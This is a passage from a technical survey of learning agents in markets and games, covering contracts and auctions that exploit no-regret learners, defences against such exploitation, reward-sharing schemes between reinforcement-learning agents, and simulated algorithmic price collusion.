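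Suppose the designer instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing. In the first 600 rounds, the agent makes a full effort and the designer keeps about 200. Full effort and half effort are almost equally profitable for the agent at this payment, so both end this half with a record of about 100. Once the payments stop, full effort loses 1/2 per round and half effort only 1/6, so the agent switches to half effort. Its losses take another 600 rounds to use up the record of 100, and in that time the agent works unpaid and produces 300. The designer's total is 500, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract, and the agent's total profit is zero.

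The agent doesn't always lose from this. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in some settings a free-fall contract makes both sides much better off than the best fixed contract. A small example of this kind has a success worth 100 and three levels of effort:

| Effort | Chance of success | Cost to the agent | Payment per success needed | Designer keeps per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0 | 0 | 12 |
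| Medium | 40% | 21 | 75 | 10 |
| High | 80% | 56 | 87.5 | 10 |

With a fixed contract, the designer does best by paying nothing. Over 700 rounds, she gets 8,400 and the agent gets nothing. She can earn more by paying slightly more than 87.5 per success for 600 rounds and then stopping. She keeps 6,000 while the agent makes a high effort. The agent then makes a medium effort for the last 100 rounds, which brings her another 4,000, for a total of about 10,000. The agent earns about 8,400 while she is paying and loses 2,100 afterwards, so it keeps about 6,300.

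The designer can afford to be generous at the start because the agent keeps working for a while after the payments stop, which lets her recover part of the cost. An agent with low swap regret would stop working soon after the payments stopped. She would then have no reason to make the generous offer and the agent would earn nothing, so a better learning algorithm can leave the agent worse off.

When there are more than two possible results, the designer can sometimes do better than free fall. Using a computer search, Guruganesh and colleagues found a case with four actions and four possible results in which the designer earns at least 0.764 per round with a more complicated plan, and at most 0.753 with the best free-fall contract.

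All these schemes depend on the designer knowing when the interaction will end. In the main example, a designer who planned for 1,200 rounds gains nothing if the work ends after round 600. If it continues past round 1,200, the agent stops making any effort, and by round 1,500 the designer's average has fallen back to that of the best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, whatever percentage advantage the designer wants, no plan can guarantee it if the range of possible end dates is wide enough. Each extra gain uses up some of the record that her earlier payments built, and rebuilding it costs money. If free fall works at all, though, the designer can still get some small advantage under any given amount of uncertainty.

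The seller in the first example takes a similar risk. If the buyer leaves after round 600, the buyer has received 600 items for free. Learners can partly protect themselves by not revealing the end date. This is easy because they can keep their regret low without knowing the date themselves.

### Learning from what other values would have done

In the auction example, checking swap regret separately for each value would not have helped the buyer. When its value was 1/2, the buyer always bid 1, and always bidding 0 instead would have gained it nothing. It would have done better by copying the bids it made when its value was 1/4, because it would then have stopped paying after round 800 and kept a gain of 200 instead of losing it all.

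Braverman and colleagues turn this into a defence. Their algorithm also lets the buyer bid as it would have bid with any lower value, and it keeps the buyer's regret low relative to each of these options as well as the fixed bids. In the example, a buyer that copied its lower-value behaviour would have paid 200 between rounds 601 and 800 and 100 afterwards. The seller's total would have been 300, the same as with a fixed price.

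The proof relies on a link to truthful (incentive-compatible) auctions. A buyer that would not have done better by acting as if its value were lower has no reason to claim a lower value. Its average chances of winning and average payments therefore satisfy the same conditions as in a truthful auction, and no such auction earns more than the Myerson revenue. The result also holds with several buyers if they all use the algorithm.

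### One strategy for all values

*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) and *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) independently give a simpler defence. Both build on work by Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, who showed in 2024 that one algorithm, online gradient ascent, protects bidders if it learns in the right terms. The new papers show that any no-regret algorithm, including multiplicative weights, works in its place.

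The bidder stops keeping a separate record for each value. It ranks its possible values from lowest to highest and decides what share of them to assign to each bid, with higher values getting higher bids. After each round, it calculates how its average profit would change if it assigned slightly more of the values to each bid. It then passes these rates of change, which form the gradient of its profit, to the no-regret algorithm as if they were the bids' rewards.

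Suppose the bidder's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. It bids 0 on the lowest 40 per cent of values, 0.3 on the next 40 per cent and 0.5 on the top 20 per cent. The seller sets a reserve price of 0.3, so the bidder wins whenever its value is above 0.4. If it made winning bids on slightly more values, the extra wins would come at values close to 0.4. The algorithm therefore credits each winning bid with 0.4 minus the bid, even though most of the bidder's wins come at higher values. The bid of 0.3 gets 0.1, the bid of 0.5 gets −0.1, and the bid of 0 gets zero.

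The average credit is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the seller's average revenue is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.22. Together they make 0.24, which is exactly what the seller would earn by posting a price of 0.4 to a rational buyer, who would accept it 60 per cent of the time. This isn't a coincidence. If $v_t$ is the lowest value at which the bidder wins in round $t$ and $p_t$ is its probability of winning, then

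$$\text{revenue}_t+\text{credit}_t=p_t\,v_t\le M,$$

where $M$ is the Myerson revenue, 0.25 in this example. Whenever the seller collects more than $M$, the average credit must be negative. But the bidder can always get a credit of zero by bidding 0, so a no-regret algorithm can't let its losses exceed its regret. Adding up over $T$ rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{revenue}_t\le M\,T+\text{Regret}(T).$$

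Regret here means the algorithm's regret when it treats the credits as rewards. Cai, Luo and colleagues show that this definition is essential. They construct a bidder with negative ordinary regret, meaning it does better than every fixed strategy, and a seller who still earns more than the Myerson revenue by a constant amount per round.

Zhao extends the proof to several bidders and lets the seller change the auction format in every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions with reserves meet both conditions, as does the format in which the item starts out free.

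### What the protection costs a bidder

The newer defence has much lower regret than the older ones. When values can be anything between 0 and 1, the regret of Braverman and colleagues' method grows as $T^{7/8}$, according to Cai, Luo and colleagues. With $K$ possible bids, regret grows as $\sqrt{TK}$ for gradient ascent and as $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for multiplicative weights with the new method. For a million rounds and 100 bids, the three regrets are about 178,000, 10,000 and 2,100 respectively, ignoring constants. Zhao proves that no algorithm can improve on the last rate, even without protection against the seller.

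The main drawback of Zhao's method is that the bidder must know how its own values are distributed. Cai, Luo and colleagues remove this requirement for a single buyer in a first-price auction. Their bidder estimates the distribution from the values it has seen and makes the estimate slightly too low, because an estimate that was too high could raise the limit on the seller's revenue above the true Myerson revenue.

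The bidder must also learn after each round what every possible bid would have won and cost. In a first-price auction, it can work this out from the lowest bid that would have won, but it can't use the method if the seller doesn't publish that figure. Braverman and colleagues' slower algorithm also works when the bidder sees only the result of its own bid.

The protection is also limited to single-item auctions. In general games, a learner still needs low swap regret, which makes it learn more slowly.

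### When the opponent is a rival bidder

A bidder also has to worry about its rivals, and most advertisers have limited budgets. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) studies repeated auctions between a learner and a strategic rival, each trying to win as much value as possible within a budget.

A budget changes what counts as exploitation, because a strategic player can then earn more by changing its strategy over time than by committing to a single mix of actions, even if the learner always responds optimally. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Each time both choose A, the strategic player also has to spend 3 from a budget that averages 1/2 per round. If it commits to a single mix, the budget is too small for it to play A often enough to make A the learner's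 best response, so it does best by always playing B, which earns 1,200 over 1,200 rounds. If it instead plays A for the first 200 rounds, which uses up the budget, and then plays B, it earns 600 + 1,000 = 1,600 against a learner that responds optimally in each phase.

The strategic player hasn't exploited the learner here, since the learner responds optimally and also earns 1,600. Fikioris and colleagues therefore compare what a strategic player earns with the most it could earn from a plan divided into phases if the learner responded optimally in each phase. A player with one budget never needs more than two phases.

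They then examine a simple rule of a kind that large advertising platforms use. The learner bids its value times a multiplier $\lambda$, and after each auction it updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta\,(\rho-\text{payment}),$$

where $\rho$ is its budget per round and $\eta$ is a small step size. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, losing an auction raises the multiplier by 0.001, and paying 0.3 lowers it by 0.002. The rule is completely predictable, so it might seem easy to exploit. But Fikioris and colleagues prove that in second-price auctions a rival can beat the two-phase benchmark by at most an amount proportional to $T^{2/3}$ in total. Leaving out constants, that is 10,000 over a million auctions, or 0.01 per auction.

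The result holds only if the learner's nonzero values are never tiny compared with the rival's. Otherwise, the rival can gain by repeatedly changing its behaviour while the multiplier is still adjusting. The result also holds in first-price auctions, but only compared with a learner that always bids a multiple of its value, which is not the best way to bid in that format. The paper also gives an example in which a rival exploits a similar rule, online gradient descent, which makes small corrections after each round too.

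A bidder can be hard to exploit and still bid badly. For example, a bidder that always bids 0 gives a seller nothing to exploit, but it never wins anything worth having. This theorem is therefore compatible with the simulations by Yang and colleagues, in which bidders' regret grew steadily under common budget rules.

### Who would adopt a defence

Advertisers already use rules like the budget rule for other reasons, so they don't need to be persuaded to adopt it. The case for the defences against sellers is less clear, because they limit what the seller earns but don't guarantee the buyer a profit. In the first example, a seller who faces a protected buyer can do no better than a fixed price, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 earn her the same amount. Over 1,200 rounds, the buyer makes 300 at the lowest price, 150 at the middle one and nothing at the highest. The unprotected buyer made 150 from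 the scheme that began with free items, so the defence could help the buyer, make no difference or hurt it, depending on which price the seller picks. Braverman and colleagues leave open how often buyers benefit from being exploitable. In contracts, agents sometimes do benefit, as in the example with three levels of effort.

The supplier of the software may also have the wrong incentives. The supplier is often the auction platform itself, which has little reason to protect bidders from its own reserve prices if it earns more when they overpay, although it may want to protect them from one another. An independent supplier would have more reason to offer the defence but would depend on the platform for information about winning bids.

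It isn't clear how urgently bidders need protection. Braverman and colleagues note that search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices, and that there is anecdotal evidence of reserves changing over time even for advertisers with no competitors. That is consistent with exploitation, but a seller might also change its reserves because demand has changed. Nobody has shown that real bidding agents are mean-based, as the strongest schemes require. Zhao cites a proof that computing a near-optimal strategy against multiplicative weights is intractable in general games. That gives bidders little protection in auctions, where a seller can profit simply by lowering its reserve price over time.

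## Learning agents that pay one another

The payments described so far came from a designer outside the game. Agents can also pay one another out of their own rewards, so no outside budget is needed. Most research on such payments starts from social dilemmas, in which every agent does best by acting selfishly but all would be better off if none did. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, and several of the papers below use the same version of it. The table gives Ana's reward, and Ben's is the same with their roles swapped.

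| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | −1 | −3 |
| Ana defects | 0 | −2 |

Cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, so two learners end up with −2 each, although both could have had −1 by cooperating.

### An agent that learns what to pay

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced a method called Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. A LIO agent has two parts. Its policy chooses actions, as in any reinforcement learning. Its incentive function takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and sets a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

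1. The agents play an episode. Each one's reward is what it earned from the game plus what the others gave it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase that total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase what it earns from the game in the second episode, less a charge for the rewards it gave in the first.

For the last step, the giver has to work out how its payments changed the others' learning. Like the planner that Baumann and colleagues trained, it takes the derivative of each recipient's update with respect to the payments, then calculates how a different update would have affected the result. The planner did this to raise the players' total payoff, whereas a LIO agent does so to raise its own earnings from the game.

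Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode, but the recipient of a payment usually takes many episodes to respond to it. Adding "give a reward" to the ordinary actions would be simpler, but within one episode the giver would see only the cost of the payment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben becomes more likely to cooperate only if the reward Ana gives him for cooperating exceeds the reward she gives him for defecting by more than 1, the amount he loses by cooperating. Ana's updates always raise the first reward and lower the second, because Ben's cooperation is worth 2 to her. Ben adjusts his rewards to Ana in the same way, so the two converge to mutual cooperation. In 20 experimental runs, the total reward came close to −2, the best possible.

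However, giving cost nothing in both the proof and this experiment, so Ana and Ben weren't really paying each other. A payment of just over 1 would still have benefited the giver, but the experiment doesn't show that agents would learn to make it if they bore the full cost.

### From the Escape Room to Cleanup

Yang and colleagues also designed a game called the Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, which opens only while a certain number of the others hold a lever. An agent loses 1 by going to the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two agents, when one must hold the lever, and 8 with three agents, when two must hold it.

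LIO agents came close to both totals. Ordinary policy-gradient agents, which adjust their action probabilities towards higher reward, had negative totals. With an extra action for paying others, they sometimes solved the game, but results varied widely between runs. LOLA, an earlier method in which an agent tries to influence other agents' learning through its own actions, also solved the game only sometimes, with widely varying results. In a one-sided version, where only the first agent could use the door and the second was an ordinary learner, LOLA found the solution in 2 of 20 runs, while LIO reliably reached a total of about 9.

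The second agent's average reward, including payments, was below zero, though it could have earned zero by staying where it was. Yang and colleagues explain that once the agent had learned to pull the lever, it rarely tried anything else, so the first agent no longer had to cover the cost of pulling it. This resembles the free-fall contracts described earlier, in which an agent keeps working after the pay has stopped. The paper leaves open how to prevent agents from using incentives to exploit one another.

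The hardest test was Cleanup, a grid world in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, but clearing waste earns nothing. In five runs on each of two maps, one LIO agent in each pair cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pairs collected nearly as much as agents under a central controller that maximised the total. Ordinary learners also cleaned, but then competed for the apples.

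The apple picker sometimes paid for cleaning attempts that removed no waste. At several points in training, the researchers tested it with a scripted partner that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Up to about episode 35,000, the apple picker paid this partner much less than one that hit the waste. After episode 40,000, it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the apple picker had forgotten the difference.

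In Cleanup, each unit given also counted against the giver as only a ten-thousandth of a unit. Yang and colleagues found that too high a penalty pushed the incentives to zero before either side could learn how the incentives could help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can learn whom to reward and for what, but weak evidence that they would give up their own reward to do it.

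LIO also requires a lot of information about the recipient. In the basic version, the giver has access to the recipient's policy and to the calculation that updates it. A decentralised version estimates the policy from the recipient's past actions, and it also solved the Escape Room, though more slowly. The giver still needs the recipient's observations and rewards, and needs to know that the recipient learns by policy gradient. A company running its own fleet of agents could provide all this, but competing firms usually couldn't. The method also assumes that recipients can't refuse a reward.

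### Gifts without conditions

A simpler approach from the same year gives agents a payment action and lets them learn to use it through ordinary learning. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed ten agents in Harvest, an orchard where apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby and a patch picked bare never recovers. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. The new action split a gift of 1 among all the agents within range. Under one rule, the giver lost the amount it gave, while under two others the gift came from a separate budget.

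Without gifts, the agents stripped the orchard from roughly episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training, then recovered. Free gifts didn't change this. When gifts were costly, performance dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier. But it isn't clear that they were paying one another for restraint. In every group, the agents eventually protected the orchard by stunning one another often enough to keep the number of pickers down, and the group with costly gifts started doing this sooner.

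In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove that such gifts can't change the pure equilibria of a game played once. An agent that gives while choosing its action is always better off taking the same action and giving nothing. Gifting therefore can't solve the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium is for both players to defect.

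Gifting can still affect which of several equilibria learners reach. In one of Wang and colleagues' stag hunts, each agent gets 2 if both hunt and 1 if it forages, but an agent that hunts alone loses 6. Hunting is therefore worthwhile only if the other agent hunts more than seven-eighths of the time. Agents with a gifting action learned to hunt together more often than agents without one, and they stopped giving by the end of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that early gifts make hunting less risky. That explanation seems incomplete, because when both agents act at the same moment, the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't make hunting any better relative to foraging. The effect probably comes from how the extra actions change the giver's own learning.

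### Contracts and fixed shares

A payment can change an equilibrium only if it depends on what the recipient does and the payer commits to it beforehand. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign binding contracts. One agent proposes a rule for transferring rewards, and every other agent can veto it. If they all accept, they play the game with the transfers in force. The agents can still choose any action, and the transfers always sum to zero.

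In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana might propose a contract in which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. A lone defector now gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and a lone cooperator gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other does. If Ben signs, both agents cooperate and get −1. If he refuses, both defect and get −2, so he signs.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can write detailed enough contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. In the proof, the proposer finds the joint plan with the highest total reward, penalizes every departure from it, and charges the others a fee for signing. The fee leaves them as well off as if they had refused, so the proposer takes all of the gain. In the example, Ana can charge Ben 1 for signing. Ben then gets −2, the same as without a contract,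 and Ana gets 0.

The theorem no longer holds if more than one agent can propose contracts, as when agents take turns for the sake of fairness. An agent can then use one contract to move the game into a state where it would lose less by refusing the next one. This strengthens its bargaining position but may lower the total.

The researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games. One was a road merge in which an ambulance loses 100 for each step of delay and the cars ahead of it lose only 1. The cars lose by holding back, so the ambulance has to pay them to do it. In each game, the researchers chose something suitable to pay for, such as clearing a piece of waste, and the contract was a single number that set the payment.

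Standard learning with contracts reached the best total reward in the prisoner's dilemma but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents. Early in training, the proposer can't tell a good contract from a bad one, because no agent has yet learned how to act under either. The researchers therefore had the agents first practise under random contracts, then learn which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this did at least as well as training a single controller for all the agents, except in Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and hardly any dilemma. Agents that could only give gifts did much worse.

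A contract of this kind must specify payments for particular actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study a simpler agreement, in which agents commit once, before the game, to hand over fixed shares of whatever they earn. They ask how large a share an agent can keep while still making cooperation a dominant strategy.

Suppose Ana and Ben give each other a share $s$ of their rewards, including losses. If both cooperate, each still gets −1. If Ana defects while Ben cooperates, her own reward is 0 and she takes on a share $s$ of his −3, so she gets $-3s$. Cooperating is therefore at least as good for her if $s$ is at least 1/3. If Ben defects, Ana gets $-3(1-s)$ by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so the threshold is again 1/3. Each can therefore keep up to two-thirds of their own reward. At exactly one-third, cooperating and defecting are equally good, so learners would need a slightly larger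 transfer to prefer cooperating.

The share of rewards that agents must give up can grow quickly with the number of agents. In one of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, each agent decides how much to invest in a common fund, which grows by 20 per cent and is then divided equally. If each agent splits the same share of its rewards equally among the others, that share must reach 40 per cent with two agents, 70 per cent with four and 85 per cent with eight before an agent benefits from investing. Willis and colleagues find that the required share depends on how the agents affect one another. In some games it doesn't rise with the number of agents, provided that the right agents share with each other.

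### Newer schemes

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) studies commitments that two sides make at once. In its opening example, each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator −2. If both players commit beforehand to pay the other 1 for defecting against a cooperator, cooperating and defecting become equally good in every case. That may be enough for rational players who can see that they both prefer to cooperate. It isn't enough for learners, for the same reason that a weakly dominant honest bid isn't. A payment of 1.1 would give them a reason to cooperate in every round.

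Payments can also lose their effect if the rewards change while the agents are learning. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study dilemmas with this kind of drift in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. In an earlier method, MATE, agents exchange tokens with a fixed value. A token worth 1 is just large enough in Ana and Ben's dilemma, but if all rewards triple, it has to be worth 3. LIO has a similar problem because the payments it has learned suit the old rewards.

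Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences in reward. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares this with its own recent average, and the two adjust their rewards by the difference. If Ana keeps defecting while Ben cooperates, they end up swapping rewards, so she gets −3 and he gets 0. Cooperation becomes dominant and remains so if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount.

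In 20 runs of each of four games, DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation under three of the four patterns of changing rewards and recovered from brief dips under the fourth. LIO sustained cooperation in only one game. MATE had matched DRIVE in most games while rewards were stable, but it lost much of its cooperation in nearly every case once they changed. DRIVE depends on truthful reports, and a false one can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong, as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge. It is therefore better suited to agents whose trainer can impose the exchange than to agents that belong to rivals.

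Payments can also form chains, where an agent that accepts a task pays others to do part of it. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) arranges players in a tree. Each player's reward depends on its own action and those of the players directly below it. The player can recommend an action to each of them and offer a payment for taking it.

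Suppose a company hires a contractor, who uses a data server:

- The server earns 0.5 if it processes data carelessly and 0.3 if it does so carefully.
- The contractor earns 0.4 from a quick job, whatever the server does. A thorough job earns it 0.3 with careful data and nothing with careless data.
- The company earns 0.2 from a quick job and 0.9 from a thorough one.

Without payments, the contractor does a quick job with careless data, and the three earn 1.1 in total. The contractor could get careful data by paying the server 0.2, but would then earn only 0.1 from a thorough job. The company must therefore pay the contractor 0.3 to match the 0.4 it would earn from a quick job. The company then keeps 0.6 instead of 0.2. The total rises to 1.5, the highest possible, although the company deals only with the contractor.

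Scheid and colleagues prove that this works for any such tree. The smallest payment that works equals what the recipient could earn from its best alternative, minus what it would earn from the requested action after paying those below it. If every player offers these payments and then acts selfishly, the total reward is as high as if they had all cooperated. As with contracts, the gain goes to whoever makes the offer.

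The players don't know these amounts at first and have to learn them from the bottom up. The contractor can't tell what a thorough job is worth to it until it knows what the server will accept, and the company has to wait for the contractor. In the proposed algorithm, each player waits until those below it respond reliably, then searches for the smallest sufficient payments, and finally learns which actions are best. The average loss of total reward shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that nobody manipulates the process, but a contractor could do so by holding out for 0.6. It would probably get it, because the company would still prefer a thorough job at that price.

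### Why users would let their agents pay

Work on the schemes above mostly assumes that agents can make payments and examines what happens. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) ask whether users would want their agents to make them. As in the meta-game of Kolumbus and Nisan, each user has a no-regret agent that plays a long repeated game. Here, each user chooses a payment rule instead of lying to her agent. The rule sets how much her agent pays each of the others after every possible outcome, and she then leaves the agents to play.

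The first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each user a payoff of 1/3. If only the second agent cooperates, the first user gets 2 and the second gets nothing. Suppose the first user's agent pays the second agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever the second agent cooperates. The second agent then earns more by cooperating than by defecting, so it learns to cooperate, while the first agent keeps defecting. The first user ends up with almost 5/3 and the second with slightly more than 1/3, so both do better than under mutual defection.

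The same thing happens in Ana and Ben's dilemma. Ana pays Ben's agent just over 1 to cooperate while her own agent defects. She gets about −1 and he gets slightly more than −2. Making her own agent cooperate as well wouldn't help her, because she would then get −1 from the game and still pay Ben 1, which is no better for her than mutual defection. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner cooperated, the LIO agent defected, and the total reward was about −3.

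| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Ana pays Ben's agent to cooperate | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Contract under which a defector pays 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Same contract, with a fee of 1 to Ana for signing | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Each hands over just over a third of its reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Ben would rather be the one who pays and defects. Ana can prevent this by also promising his agent a very large sum whenever her own agent cooperates. Her agent then learns never to cooperate, so the promise costs her almost nothing, and Ben can't afford to outbid it. His best choice is to pay nothing and accept slightly more than −2. This is an equilibrium up to an arbitrarily small error, and there is another with the roles reversed.

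One-sided payments therefore improve on mutual defection here but don't reach mutual cooperation. This fits a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie, cited in *CoopEval* (2026), that unilateral promises don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language-model agents, the agents vote on contracts instead.

In many other games, too, at least one user gains by starting to pay. Suppose the agents currently play $x$, and user $i$ wants them to play $y$. Kolumbus and colleagues show that she gains by paying for the change if

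$$w(y)-w(x)\;>\;\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\max_{s_j}u_j(s_j,y_{-j})-u_j(x)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the users' total payoff. The left side is the gain in the total. The right side is what the others could each get by responding optimally to $y$, minus what they get now, and she has to leave them at least that much. In the dilemma, Ben's cooperation alone raises the total by 1, and the right side is zero because his best reply to a defector is what he does already. Mutual cooperation would raise the total by 2, but the right side would also be 2, because Ben could get 0 by defecting against a cooperator.

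The condition is easiest to meet if $y$ is an equilibrium with a higher total than $x$, because at least one user then earns more at $y$ and, as with steering, the cost per round of getting there shrinks to zero. In the stag hunt from the section on steering, where hare is worth 0.5, Ana can promise Ben's agent 0.51 whenever it hunts stag alone. Stag becomes strictly better for Ben's agent, Ana's agent learns to join it, and Ana no longer has to pay. Zhang and colleagues needed an outside designer to make these payments, but a hunter gains enough from the switch to make them herself.

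Any finite game is therefore unstable without payments if it has a coarse correlated equilibrium with a lower total payoff than its best pure Nash equilibrium. "Unstable" here means only that some no-regret agents would settle on the worse outcome, and that one of their users would then want to pay. Common algorithms might still find the better equilibrium without payments. The theory assumes that users know the payoffs and keep their payment rules fixed long enough for the agents to learn.

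Payments can help a user even in some games with only one possible outcome, because she can use them to commit her own agent to an action. For example, the firm that earlier raised its output to 1/4 by reporting a false cost could report its true cost and get the same result by promising to pay its rival a large sum whenever its own agent produces anything other than 1/4.

With only two users, neither can end up worse off in an equilibrium with payments than without them. If one were worse off, she could instruct her agent to return whatever it received and pay nothing else, which would restore the original game. This guarantee no longer holds with three or more users, because a user can't cancel payments between others. Someone outside the group of paying players has even less protection.

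### When the seller bears the cost

In an auction, the seller is that outsider. In the earlier second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, two multiplicative-weights agents brought the price down to about 0.27 without any payments. Here, the value of 1 is Ana's and the value of 0.5 is Ben's.

Suppose Ana sets two rules for her agent. Whenever it bids 1, it pays Ben's agent 0.01 if that agent bids 0. Whenever it bids anything else, it pays Ben's agent a very large sum. Her agent learns always to bid 1 to avoid the large payment. Ben's agent then can't win at a profit, and all its losing bids would be equally good without the 0.01. The payment makes 0 its single best bid, so Ana wins every auction at a price of 0 and pays Ben's agent 0.01 each time.

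Ana's payment works like the designer's bonus for honest bidding in the section on steering, but it serves the opposite purpose. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders with any no-regret agents, as long as one value is higher than all the others. The other users can't do better by making payments too, because changing how Ana's agent bids would cost them more than the item is worth. Ana's payments can be as small as she likes, so the bidders keep almost the whole value and the seller's revenue per round goes to zero. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee that users would reach it.

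First-price auctions are harder to rig because, as before, Ben's agent has a reason to compete when Ana's agent bids low. Ana can still gain by paying Ben's agent whenever it bids 0. For mean-based agents whose bids settle, her best such payment is 0.25, half of Ben's value. Ben's agent then competes only at prices that leave it a profit of at least 0.25, so neither agent bids above 0.25. Ben's agent bids 0 about three-quarters of the time and wins about 18 per cent of the auctions.

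| Auction with values of 1 and 0.5 | Ana earns | Ben earns | Seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, honest bids | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second-price, learning agents | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Second-price, learning agents, Ana pays 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First-price, learning agents | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| First-price, learning agents, Ana pays 0.25 for bids of 0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the seller loses four-fifths of its revenue. The item also sometimes goes to Ben, which loses about 9 per cent of the maximum value. This is close to the worst case for any pair of values. In simulations of 100,000 auctions with multiplicative-weights agents, the bids closely matched the predictions.

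Ben might respond with payments of his own, so the last row may not be an equilibrium between the users. But Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two bidders and mean-based agents, both users earn more in every equilibrium than they would without payments, and the seller earns less. With more bidders, they prove only that at least one user has an incentive to start making payments.

Feldman and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a first-price auction with two bidders who value the item at 1 brings in revenue of about 0.26. Earlier work had no natural way for learners to reach this outcome, but these payments make it more plausible. If one bidder pays the other $1/e$, or about 0.37, for each bid of 0, ordinary mean-based agents produce exactly the distribution of bids in that worst case. The payer would do even better by paying 0.5, and the seller would then collect 0.25.

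Researchers usually measure success in social dilemmas by the total reward of the agents in the game. Both auctions are successes by that measure, because the users replace costly competition with cooperation and share the gain. But an agreement between the players in Cleanup creates apples that nobody would otherwise have had, while an agreement in the second-price auction only moves money from the seller to the bidders.

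A seller can limit the damage with a reserve price, because the winner has to pay at least that much. Randomising the auction gives only limited protection. In the "staircase" auction of Aggarwal and colleagues, Ana's price doesn't depend on Ben's bid, so she gains nothing by paying him. But with a million rounds, the seller uses that auction in only about 3 per cent of them, so Ben's agent loses only 0.002 per round by bidding 0 instead of its true value. Ana would save nearly 0.5, enough to cover that loss many times over.

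Competition law restricts payments like these between firms, but it isn't clear how regulators would detect them between software agents or whom they would hold responsible. Trading bots in blockchain markets already make such payments to have their transactions carried out ahead of others, sometimes as part of strategies that would be illegal on a traditional exchange. Kolumbus and colleagues describe this practice as widespread and largely unregulated, although the British and European financial regulators have published reviews of it.

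## Tacit collusion among learning bidders and sellers

Learning agents can also collude tacitly, keeping prices away from the competitive level without paying one another or exchanging messages. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement before they hold firms liable for collusion, and agents that learn to collude by trial and error leave no such evidence. Most of what researchers know about such collusion comes from simulations of agents that use Q-learning to estimate the value of each action.

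### Sellers that learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set off most of this research. It simulates two firms with similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. When one firm raises its price, some of its customers switch to the other firm and some stop buying. Each firm's agent chooses among 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers both prices from the previous round, so it has to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations. The agents start by choosing at random and explore less over time. A session ends when neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds, which usually takes hundreds of thousands of rounds in total.

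If the firms met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn about 0.22. If they maximised their joint profit, each would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34. Calvano and colleagues measure where the agents end up between these two points by the profit gain,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after training, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit. The profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination of learning rate and exploration they tried. In their main setting it was 85 per cent, and it fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

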